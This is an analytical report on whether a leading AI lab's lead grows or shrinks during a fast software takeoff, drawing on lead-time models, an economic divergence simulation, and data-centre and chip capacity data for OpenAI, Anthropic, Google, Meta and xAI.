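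How faster progress changes a lead depends on where the new ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader stays the same number of months ahead and its lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead in ideas then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

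This correction persuaded Kokotajlo that his original argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He associated slower takeoffs with widely shared progress, which makes a decisive advantage harder to get. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to have such an advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure, and his example doesn't show what share of research, between 10% and 100%, would make the leader's position safe.

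It is also unclear whether the correction applies to the lead that matters most. One reader asked whether the power to dominate others would depend on the lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted his model was crude on this point. If that power depends on the lead in ideas, shared progress mostly stops the leader's advantage from growing but doesn't remove it.

Mertens and colleagues attributed more than twice as much of the past improvement in frontier AI to methods everyone shares as to differences between companies. Most of that shared knowledge came from human researchers changing jobs, publishing papers and talking to one another. In the scenario, one company could have 10,000 AI systems doing research, none of which would move to a competitor or post results online. The share of progress kept secret would probably rise just as progress sped up, bringing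 the companies closer to the case in which they share no progress.

### Building on the leader's newest model

A follower may be able to skip some of the research the leader had to do. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to develop GPT-7 and GPT-7 to develop GPT-8, then sells access to GPT-8. A competitor could use GPT-8 to develop a model as good as GPT-9 without paying for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8. On this argument, using each model to build the next doesn't protect a leader that sells access to its latest model, because its customers can use that model to build the next one too.

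This requires the leader to sell its best model, but it could keep that model for its own researchers and sell a weaker general model, or one that is strong only in a narrow field. It could also earn money from the products its AI develops. Laboratories already do some of this. For example, OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it.

A shortage of chips gives the leader another reason to keep its model to itself. If a competitor rents GPT-8 to do research, it takes up some of OpenAI's chips, which OpenAI then can't use for its own research. OpenAI could limit each customer's use without banning anyone.

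Delayed releases also weaken the competitor's position. If the leader sells each model four months after it starts using it, the AI researchers a competitor rents are at least four months out of date. A four-month lag leaves the competitor with about half the leader's effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it does today, but only one ten-thousandth if it grows tenfold a month.

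In Gan's model, secrecy would hurt some followers far more than others. If no knowledge spread from the leader, the follower in the main example would need about 20 months to automate machine learning engineering. By then, the leader would have been at the top of the scale for two months. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would finish less than two months after it, even with no help. If neither got new chips, this follower would finish six months after the leader, having repeated the leader's path exactly.

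Secrecy can therefore stop small developers from competing, but it can't stop an equally capable developer that is already pursuing the same approach. Its effect on two or three leading laboratories depends on whether each can discover the next steps alone. Gan assumes that more research always raises capability at a predictable rate, which implies that they can. If progress instead depends on a few surprising ideas, a follower with plenty of chips might take a long time to find one that the leader keeps secret.

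Keeping a model internal also costs money. In first making his argument, Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had survived for years on its parent company's money while losing about a billion dollars a year. Critics replied that in a fast-growing economy, a project that sold its technology would soon have much more to spend than one that didn't. This reply is strong if the takeoff lasts many years, but weaker if it lasts less than a year, because extra revenue can't buy a data centre that takes longer than that to build. The leader would mainly need enough money to pay its staff, electricity bills and lenders for a few months.

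The effect of leaks is harder to judge. Two participants in the debate about outgrowing the world disagreed completely on whether copying would keep up with invention. One argued that engineers take months to work out how a new product was made, which would be far too slow if the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal speed. The other thought copying should speed up at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with clues that the inventor didn't have.

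The two arguments about whether a lead grows or shrinks assume different followers. The first assumes human engineers trying to copy a superintelligence's work, while the second assumes that both sides have AI of similar ability. In the multipolar scenario, the closest rivals have capable AI of their own, so copying would speed up too. But a rival whose AI is months behind would copy more slowly than the leader invents, and by the time it finished, the leader might have developed something better.

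### When the software gains run out

When the leader's progress slows near the limit of software improvement, a rival that is still improving catches up even if its own progress never speeds up. In the table, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a month for six months and then stops growing, and a rival follows the same path three months later.

| Month | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Leader's advantage |
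|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | None | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 8 | 1,000,000 times | 100,000 times | 10 times |
| 9 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times | None |

The leader's calendar lead is now the time it has to turn better software into a more lasting advantage. In this example, it has three months at the final level before a rival arrives. The example's ceiling of six orders of magnitude is the lowest that Davidson and Houlden considered. Under their highest, sixteen orders of magnitude, reaching the ceiling would take 16 months at the same speed, but the leader would still be alone there for only three months.

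The main disagreement in the debate about outgrowing the world was whether three or six months would be long enough. One participant thought a leader could use the time to design robots, convert factories and begin an *industrial explosion*, in which machines build more machines at an accelerating rate. He thought the leader might control more than half of the world's productive capacity by the time a rival had equally good AI. He also put the chance that superintelligent systems could develop advanced nanotechnology in under three months at between 5% and 50%.

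The other participant doubted that robots and factories could double in number every few months so soon after the software gains. He also said the leader would need the cooperation of companies such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of those chips. Both have knowledge they could keep on disconnected computers and in the heads of their staff. If the leader demanded too much, they could wait six months and deal with the second developer.

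His opponent answered that the leader could buy such companies, lure away their staff or hire their suppliers. That might work, but the suppliers' machines took years to produce, and replacing them would probably take months even with much better designs. A calendar lead of three months is too short for that delay unless the leader can also stop its rivals from reaching the same level of software. The argument for a single winner is therefore much weaker once software progress levels off, unless the leader's calendar lead is long or industry can grow far faster than it ever has.

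### Two economies over twenty years

Rivals with equally good software can still end up with very different economies. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND study mentioned earlier, modelled a leading and a following bloc of countries over 20 years. The model follows three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The main equations, without the leader's temporary head start, are:

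change in quality gap = λ × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap − decay × use gap − hardware limit

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap − decay × hardware gap

If λ is negative, the quality gap tends to close as knowledge spreads. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware. The hardware limit applies only when the leader's advantage in use exceeds its advantage in hardware.

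A gap can grow even if λ is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if β × ρ is larger than the product of the rates at which the quality and use gaps close. For example, if each gap closes by 20% a year, the product of those rates is 0.04, so the gap grows if β and ρ are both 0.21. The leader then learns from use and expands use through learning faster than its rival can copy it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random settings for λ (−0.30 to 0.50), β and ρ (0 to 1), and μ (0.003 to 0.1). The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Across these eight combinations, the blocs converged in 20–24% of runs and the gap kept growing in the rest, about 79% on average. By year 20, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times its rival's in 39–62% of runs.

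A longer head start had little effect on whether the blocs diverged but made large gaps more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a two-year head start.

Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ. In 80 others, the leader used its higher income to buy hardware, ran more AI on it and learned from the results. In the last two, learning from use was enough without the hardware loop. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for economic dominance.

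The high share of diverging runs comes largely from the choice of settings. Sytsma drew λ evenly from its range, five eighths of which is positive, and every positive value makes the gap grow. So about 62% of the runs had to diverge whatever the other settings were. Of the roughly 1,500 remaining runs, more than half converged and only about 5% reached a 100-fold gap, so dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible in the model but uncommon.

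"Intelligence explosion" also has a very broad meaning here. It includes a λ of 0.01, at which the quality gap would take about 70 years to double on its own. The runs with a positive λ took ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, so most of them were much slower than the takeoff in this scenario.

The upper end of the range for λ depends on Sytsma's assumption that only the leader automates AI research, which does not hold in the multipolar scenario. Sytsma also assumed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the extra speed becomes a lasting gap because rivals copy the rest. Together these assumptions give a λ of about 0.5. If several blocs automate research within months of one another, the leader's extra speed lasts only until the others catch up, so a λ that high is hard to justify for 20 years.

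The model also leaves out military force, alliances and losing control of AI, and Sytsma warns against reading it as a forecast. Its linear equations let gaps grow without limit, although Sytsma notes that catching up might get easier as the gap widens. The hardware loop is the more useful result for the four laboratories. Even if they finish the takeoff with equally good software, the one with the most income could buy more chips and pull ahead over the following decade. In the model, once the leader's income was five times its rival's, the strongest package of restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% with one.

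### Where each case holds

A lead of a few months can matter very little or a great deal. The next table shows how much more effective compute the leader would have than a rival with the same chips, depending on how fast software improves and how far behind the rival is.

| Pace of software progress | Two weeks behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace (3 times a year) | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
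| 6 times as fast | 1.3 times | 5 times | 27 times |
| 20 times as fast | 2.5 times | 240 times | 59,000 times |
| Tenfold a month | 3 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the second row, three years of progress fit into one with no added chips. A laboratory three months behind would be at a real disadvantage, but it could make up the difference if it had five times as many chips as the leader. Several laboratories could remain in contention. At 20 times the recent pace, no plausible difference in chips would compensate for a three-month lag, and only rivals within a few weeks of the leader would stay close.

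The pace of AI progress depends on how strongly that progress feeds back into research. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation doesn't guarantee that research keeps accelerating by itself. Weak feedback makes several winners more likely, because the leader's head start of a few months never becomes a large lead in capability.

The share of progress that stays secret determines how far behind the rivals are. If most progress is public, the calendar lead shrinks as research speeds up, and the four laboratories could move from the right of the table towards the left. If each laboratory relies mainly on its own AI researchers and keeps their results secret, the gaps stay as they were when the takeoff began. The laboratory that gets the method in the summer stays about three months behind, and the other two stay about six months behind.

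If progress is fast and mostly secret, the outcome depends on how soon the software gains run out. If they run out early, rivals could reach the same level within months, so the leader would have to secure a lasting advantage before then. The longer the gains continue, the longer the leader keeps a large advantage that it could use before anyone else catches up. A single winner is most likely if the leader starts at least several months ahead and its secret gains continue for a long time. Several winners are more likely if the lead is only a few weeks or the gains end early.

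Frontier companies have often matched each other within three months, which puts them near the middle of the table. For leads of that size, whether the loop makes software progress 6 or 20 times as fast matters more than another month of lead. If software levels off while several companies are still close, they will differ mostly in how many chips they have and how soon they can install more.

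## When the ordered chips and data centres arrive

A developer that starts building a very large data centre today can usually begin using the first part of it in one to three years. During a nine-month takeoff, each developer would therefore receive only the buildings that were already well advanced when the takeoff began.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Some figures cover only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and other overheads, which add 20–50%. Researchers often express compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

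### From decision to running cluster

The developer, or a cloud company building for it, first needs land, permits and a source of power. It then puts up a building with cooling and electrical equipment, installs racks of chips, connects them into a network and tests the cluster. The times below come from a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, Epoch AI's method for dating new sites, and *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026).

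| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Connecting to the grid | 7–10 years in several American metropolitan areas |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Obtaining transformers and other electrical equipment | Over a year, with 3–5 years for some parts |
| Constructing a data centre | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for a very large one |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Fitting out a roofed building, including racks and network | About 5 months |

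Many of these steps overlap, so the whole process takes less time than the steps added together. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the large sites that Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. The search for land and power can start much earlier. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the time from buying land to delivering a data centre at more than four years in some cases.

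Elon Musk's company xAI has been the fastest builder. It finished its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days by converting a warehouse. It avoided waiting for a grid connection at its second, Colossus 2 in Memphis, by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity there at about 1,300 MW.

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that larger compute orders take longer to fill. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. At about $3 billion it needs a new data centre, and at $10–30 billion it may also need a new power plant. An order of $300 billion exceeds the capacity of the world's chip factories, and a new factory takes four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they fund the next,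 so each delay pushes back the later stages. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay it until about 2035.

Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The essay had assumed growth of 2.2 times a year. Lenders have also been bolder than it expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google and the chip company Broadcom made the lending less risky by agreeing to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

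### What is running and what is under construction

The next table shows power for computing, excluding cooling. The operating figures come from Epoch AI's *Data centers* and the plans from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. About 80% of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site and users | Operating in November 2026 | Planned total | Expected completion |
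|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI, Anthropic, Cursor) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 824 MW | Complete, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | None | 1,750 MW | 2028, disputed |
| Hyperion (Meta) | None | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Data centre capacity arrives in stages, as it did at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began in May 2024 and the first of eight buildings started operating 16 months later, in September 2025. The second followed in December, two more in about May 2026 and another two by September, when Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around the start of November, but Oracle hadn't given a date for them. At 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, the site has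 400,000 chips, the lower end of the forecast quoted at the start of this report.

A developer can train a major model at a data centre before the whole site is running. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene and released it in April 2026, when only two of the site's eight buildings were operating.

Colossus 2 grew even faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025, next to an existing building. The site had 278,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025, twice as many by April 2026 and four times as many by June. By late November it had about 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects 1.8 million in the first quarter of 2027.

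The rest of Stargate is much further from completion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with a planned total of more than 9 GW, including cooling. Only Abilene was operating in April 2026. Epoch AI expected five of the other six to be complete in the last quarter of 2028 and had no date for the sixth, in Ohio. If all seven are finished, they will hold about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much AI compute as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. The first buildings in Milam and Shackelford counties, Texas, were due to be ready for equipment in late 2026, so some of this capacity should be running well before 2028.

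The more than 10 GW that OpenAI says it has secured is capacity covered by agreements, and the company had 1.9 GW in use at the end of 2025. Plans can also change after construction starts. OpenAI intended to expand its Abilene data centre to 2.1 GW but moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

Meta's Hyperion data centre will probably come online in one large step. Epoch AI projects no operating compute at the site until January 2028, when 3.7 million H100-equivalents should become available. The 2025 essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030, so the forecast has moved earlier.

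Anthropic has contracts for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The suppliers are delivering them in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and lenders expect to have paid out $24 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans by summer 2027. Five data centres with 1.43 GW of computing power are being built to house Anthropic's equipment, so adding the two figures would double-count capacity. Because several builders are working in different places, Anthropic can receive capacity from them in parallel. It also has the Amazon site at New Carlisle and rents capacity from xAI.

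### How much of the 2026 capacity is late

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW of American data centres to open during the year but had found only about 5 GW under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that developers would delay or cancel half of the year's capacity.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim. They find from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. They also argue that most of the missing capacity was never realistic. One company announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Companies have asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 GW of new demand, almost five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues count a project as likely only when it has at least two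 of three things: land, a workable source of power and permits. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for large cloud companies' own data centres and by less than 5% for rented buildings.

SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. Epoch AI's data allow a small independent check. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that five sites would each have at least 800,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November. Abilene and New Carlisle reached their projected levels, and Colossus 2 went well above its projection. Meta's Prometheus had 770,000 instead of a million. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to have 990,000 but wasn't among the five largest, so it had less than 769,000. Two of the sites were behind schedule, but the five together had at least 83% of the projected compute. Five sites are a small sample, and Epoch AI may record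 new capacity late. Still, the result is much closer to SemiAnalysis's view than to the headlines.

Some data centres are seriously delayed. The builder of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 MW in four months but took 10 or 11, which was still fast for the industry.

Stargate's New Mexico site has had more trouble. Its developers planned two gas-fired plants, each just below the pollution limit that would trigger a stricter permit. State officials found that both could exceed the limit and postponed their decision. In April 2026, Oracle replaced the turbines with cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, but Oracle told investors in June that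 it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI still listed 2028 in November.

Local opposition has stopped few projects that were this far along. By April 2026, at least 12 states had bills to suspend data-centre construction, but most places that passed restrictions had few projects under way. Maine's legislature approved a statewide ban when less than 5 MW of capacity was planned there, and the governor vetoed it. Developers that lose a local vote often move to another county, which delays them by months.

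Chips could become a tighter limit than buildings. Every leading AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory*, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, reports that he expects a severe shortage of this memory. Patel thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without a crisis. His firm's evidence on grid connections looks less encouraging, but developers can build their own gas plants instead of relying on the grid, whereas they have no substitute for the memory.

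### Waiting for the next generation of chips

Blackwell followed Hopper, the generation of Nvidia's main AI chips that includes the H100. Rubin is next, about two years after Blackwell. A Rubin rack should do roughly twice as much work as a Blackwell rack. Rubin Ultra, due about a year after Rubin, will fit more computing power into each rack.

The gain in compute per unit of power matters more when electricity is scarce. Abilene provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of electricity used for computing. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 3,000 per megawatt for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, which should be complete in late 2028. A developer that fills its last available building with Blackwell chips gives up more than half the compute that later chips could provide there.

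Waiting for a new generation of chips also sets developers back, because the chips take a long time to arrive in bulk. Oracle began delivering Blackwell racks to Abilene in June 2025, and the last two buildings there opened about 17 months later. Factories produce the racks gradually, and early systems often need repairs and adjustments. Developers therefore tend to finish one group of sites with one generation and build the next group for its successor, which can leave long gaps between large additions.

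Epoch AI's projections show such gaps. At the sites Epoch tracks, Meta has no dated capacity addition between October 2026 and January 2028, and OpenAI has none between late February 2027 and January 2028. The real gaps are probably shorter, because the database covers less than half of the world's AI compute and doesn't date every stage. Both companies also rent capacity elsewhere. But a takeoff that began in the spring of 2027 could happen almost entirely while neither company was opening a major new site of its own.

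### Who has the chips now

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were in use if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

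Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the operating total:

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million in operation |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |

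The OpenAI figure is the most certain because the company has published its total power capacity. Google and Meta own more chips than OpenAI rents, but they need many of them for other work, such as serving cloud customers and running the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

A developer can grow without building anything by renting the remaining chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A leader that believed it was in a takeoff could try to make more such deals within weeks, although long contracts tie up much of the supply. OpenAI had about 10–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so even renting all the rest would have given it at most 7 to 10 times as much compute.

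This reserve will shrink if the leaders keep growing faster than the industry. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its spending each year, starting from about $1 trillion.

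### Expected growth over three years

The final table shows each developer's expected compute as a multiple of what it has at the end of 2026. The lower figure counts only stages at tracked sites for which Epoch AI gives both a date and a compute estimate. The higher figure assumes that compute triples every year, which is close to the recent growth of the world total. It is also close to OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, if the forecast's "low double-digit" gigawatts means about 12.

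| Developer | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.3–1.7 | 1.3–3 | 6–9 | 8–27 | Whether the Stargate sites finish in 2028 |
| Anthropic | 1.1–1.7 | 1.3–3 | 1.8–9 | 1.8–27 | Four sites have no published opening date |
| Google | 1.2–1.7 | 2–3 | 2.5–9 | 2.5–27 | How much goes to cloud customers |
| Meta | 1.1–1.7 | 1.1–3 | 3.5–9 | 3.5–27 | Whether Hyperion opens on time |
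| xAI | 1.2–1.7 | 1.2–3 | 1.2–9 | 1.2–27 | How much it rents out, and its plans after early 2027 |

OpenAI's figures include sites it shares with Microsoft. Anthropic's lower figures are probably underestimates, because they leave out four of the five data centres built for its equipment. If those four opened during 2027 with as much compute per megawatt as the fifth, Anthropic's 12-month figure would be about 2 instead of 1.3.

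The six-month column is fairly reliable, since anything due to run by mid-2027 is already well under way. The 36-month estimates are little more than extrapolation, and the higher ones would require AI spending to keep growing by about 70% a year until the end of 2029.

Even if the four laboratories in the opening example tripled their compute every year, it would grow only about 2.3-fold during their nine-month takeoff. For most of that time, they would use chips that were running or nearly ready when the takeoff began. Hyperion and most of Stargate would open around the time the takeoff ended or later.

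## How much late hardware is still worth

Hardware that arrives after a takeoff has ended may look like a waste of money. A discussion that led to this argument began in January 2025, when Hoogland posted about DeepSeek-R1 in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* the day after DeepSeek released its paper on the model. A distilled version of R1 with only 7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics benchmarks. Hoogland expected advanced capabilities to fit into small models that run on ordinary hardware, although training still needed industrial amounts of compute.

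Someone in the discussion quoted Jim Fan of Nvidia, who thought DeepSeek had made a given gain in intelligence ten times cheaper, so the same chips would now produce AI ten times as powerful. Another participant answered that if such gains continued, OpenAI's plan to keep acquiring training compute into 2029 was "either lies or a mistake". That participant later no longer fully endorsed one point in the comment, apparently this one.

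A further reply gave the argument in more detail. Its author granted that cheap planning for 2029 probably makes sense under a very wide range of forecasts. But the author thought Fan's picture implied an extremely fast and multipolar timeline, in which an expensive order for 2029 would make sense only if AI got stuck near human level, meaning a model slightly smarter than o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time, with very good supporting software. If AI could improve beyond that point with little compute, it would do so quickly, and the world would become very unpredictable before 2029.

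This leaves out a middle case, in which AI keeps improving beyond that level but needs more hardware to do so. The period since then looks more like this middle case, because the leading models of 2026 are well ahead of o3 and their developers have kept adding chips. OpenAI's computing power grew from 0.6 GW in 2024 to 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026).

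Others in the discussion gave reasons to order the hardware anyway. One thought the decisive period would most likely come in 2027 but found both 2026 and 2032 plausible, and would want to hedge in OpenAI's position. That person didn't know whether Stargate would open in stages or all at once in 2029, but another was almost certain it wouldn't open all at once.

One objection to the idea that better algorithms make chips less valuable is that a developer will want to run as much AI as possible at key strategic moments, especially if its competitors have algorithms nearly as good as its own. *DeepSeek*, a collection of reactions to the company's success, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI making a similar point, that algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling are complementary. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who expected DeepSeek's techniques to perform much better with ten times the compute.

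Brown and Todd are right that the two gains multiply. But the person who first called OpenAI's plan a mistake could agree and still argue that in a fast takeoff, chips due in 2029 would arrive after the key moments had passed. Whether that is true depends on how quickly software reduces the need for chips.

### A model of who crosses first

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its round numbers don't describe any real company. Suppose that a leading laboratory needs *s* times as much compute as it has to reach transformative capability, and that better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, the laboratory needs only s ÷ aᵗ times what it has. It crosses the threshold when that number falls to 1:

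leader's crossing time = ln(s) ÷ ln(a)

A follower has 1/*q* of the leader's compute, so it starts with a shortfall of s × q. It also learns each method *d* years after the leader:

follower's crossing time = ln(s × q) ÷ ln(a) + d

The follower therefore crosses ln(q) ÷ ln(a) + d years after the leader if neither receives new chips.

Suppose the leader is short of compute by a factor of 30 and has four times as much as the follower. The follower learns new methods four months after the leader. After two years, the leader receives a hardware order that multiplies its compute by ten, and the follower receives nothing.

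| Yearly fall in the compute required | Leader crosses | Follower crosses | Leader's time with the new hardware before the follower crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Month 24 | Month 56 | 32 months |
| 10 times | Month 18 | Month 29 | 5 months |
| 60 times | Month 10 | Month 18 | None |

In the first row, the hardware order determines when the leader crosses the threshold. Without it, the leader would not cross until month 37. In the second row, the leader crosses six months before delivery. If its takeoff then lasts nine months, as in the opening example, the new hardware arrives two thirds of the way through. In the last row, the leader has finished a nine-month takeoff and the follower has also crossed the threshold by month 19, five months before the hardware arrives.

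With these settings, the order helps the leader reach the threshold sooner only if *a* is below about 5.5. The follower reaches the threshold before the delivery only if *a* is above about 18. Between those values, the leader reaches the threshold without the new chips but receives them before the follower gets there.

Most estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier are near the lower boundary. The usual figure for pre-training is 3, and the estimate from newer benchmarks is about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. At Scher's best guess of 20, both laboratories would cross the threshold before the delivery, but that figure is for catch-up progress, so it fits the follower better than the leader.

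A more realistic estimate has the requirement fall faster for the follower once the leader crosses, because the follower then knows the goal is possible and can copy some of the work. If the requirement falls sixfold a year until the leader crosses in month 23, and twentyfold a year for the follower after that, the follower crosses in month 31. By then the leader has had the new hardware for about seven months, compared with 12 months if the requirement had kept falling sixfold a year.

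These rates also assume that AI does little to speed up research before the leader crosses. If software were already improving at six times the usual rate of threefold a year, the leader would close its shortfall in about six months. The delivery date would then affect who crossed first only if the hardware was due very soon.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that only the leader expands, that its chips arrive together and on time, and that it can use them from the first day. It also treats the threshold as a fixed amount of effective compute, with no lucky discoveries or failed training runs. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how long the leader has the new hardware before the follower crosses the threshold.

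| Change | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 months | 5 months | None |
| The follower also expands tenfold in month 24 | 7 months | None | None |
| The leader needs six months to put the chips to use | 26 months | None | None |
| The delivery is a year late | 20 months | None | None |
| The follower learns each method 12 months late | 40 months | 13 months | 2 months |

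If the follower also expands, the leader loses most of its advantage. When the requirement falls threefold a year, expanding lets the follower cross in month 31 instead of month 56. The leader's order is still worth making, because without it the leader would not cross until month 37, six months after the follower.

When the requirement falls tenfold a year, the leader has only five months with the new hardware, so almost any problem removes its advantage. A large training run takes about three months, and a developer may need longer to learn to work at the new scale. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects AI progress to trail growth in compute, partly because developers have to build the supporting systems, find more data and avoid ruining a very expensive run. Developers can start running more copies of an existing model much sooner.

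The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to use what they had more effectively. If this is right, the requirement could keep falling at close to its old rate for much of the two-year wait, which supports the constant rate used in the model. It would also mean that cancelling an order does little harm to research at first.

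Staged delivery makes the order more useful. Suppose each laboratory's compute triples every year, reaching nine times its starting level after two years, slightly less than with the single large delivery. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the leader crosses in month 19 instead of 24. If it falls tenfold a year, the leader crosses in month 12 instead of 18, and if it falls sixtyfold, in month 8 instead of 10. At these three rates, the follower crosses in months 28, 20 and 14.

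The reply about stages is therefore a good one even when progress is fast. Chips that arrive in the first year help the leader cross the threshold sooner at all three rates of progress, although they save only two months at the highest rate. The chips due last may arrive too late, and for the four laboratories these include the chips for most of the sites planned for 2028 and 2029.

### What new chips do after the jump

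More chips are still useful after a developer crosses the threshold. A laboratory that runs 10,000 AI researchers could run 100,000 if a delivery increased its compute tenfold. A reply to Hoogland likewise argued that even if capabilities spread to everyone, some actors would still have far more hardware to run the same models on, and that extra thinking helps a great deal in many areas.

Kokotajlo expects the advantage of size to grow during a takeoff. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, he wrote that AI has strong returns to scale and that small organisations would struggle to compete with giant data centres and training runs. For this reason, the players in the group's war games are usually a leading company and a handful of close followers. This is a good reason to have many chips when the takeoff starts, but chips that arrive later help only if developers can still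 gain from competing.

New hardware also speeds up experiments. In Forethought's formula for the speed of software progress, a delivery that multiplies compute by ten also multiplies thinking by ten, so progress becomes ten times as fast whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. Duplicated work would reduce this speedup somewhat. The elasticity does affect how much the laboratory has already done when the chips arrive.

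Suppose a laboratory can do 900 times as much thinking as before but has to wait nine months for its chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, software progress runs at about twice today's speed, so the laboratory completes about a year and a half of ordinary progress during the wait. Its takeoff has hardly begun when the chips arrive and make research ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, progress initially runs at 30 times today's speed, and the laboratory could complete more than 20 years' worth during the wait if ideas didn't get harder to find. The new chips may then have little left to speed up.

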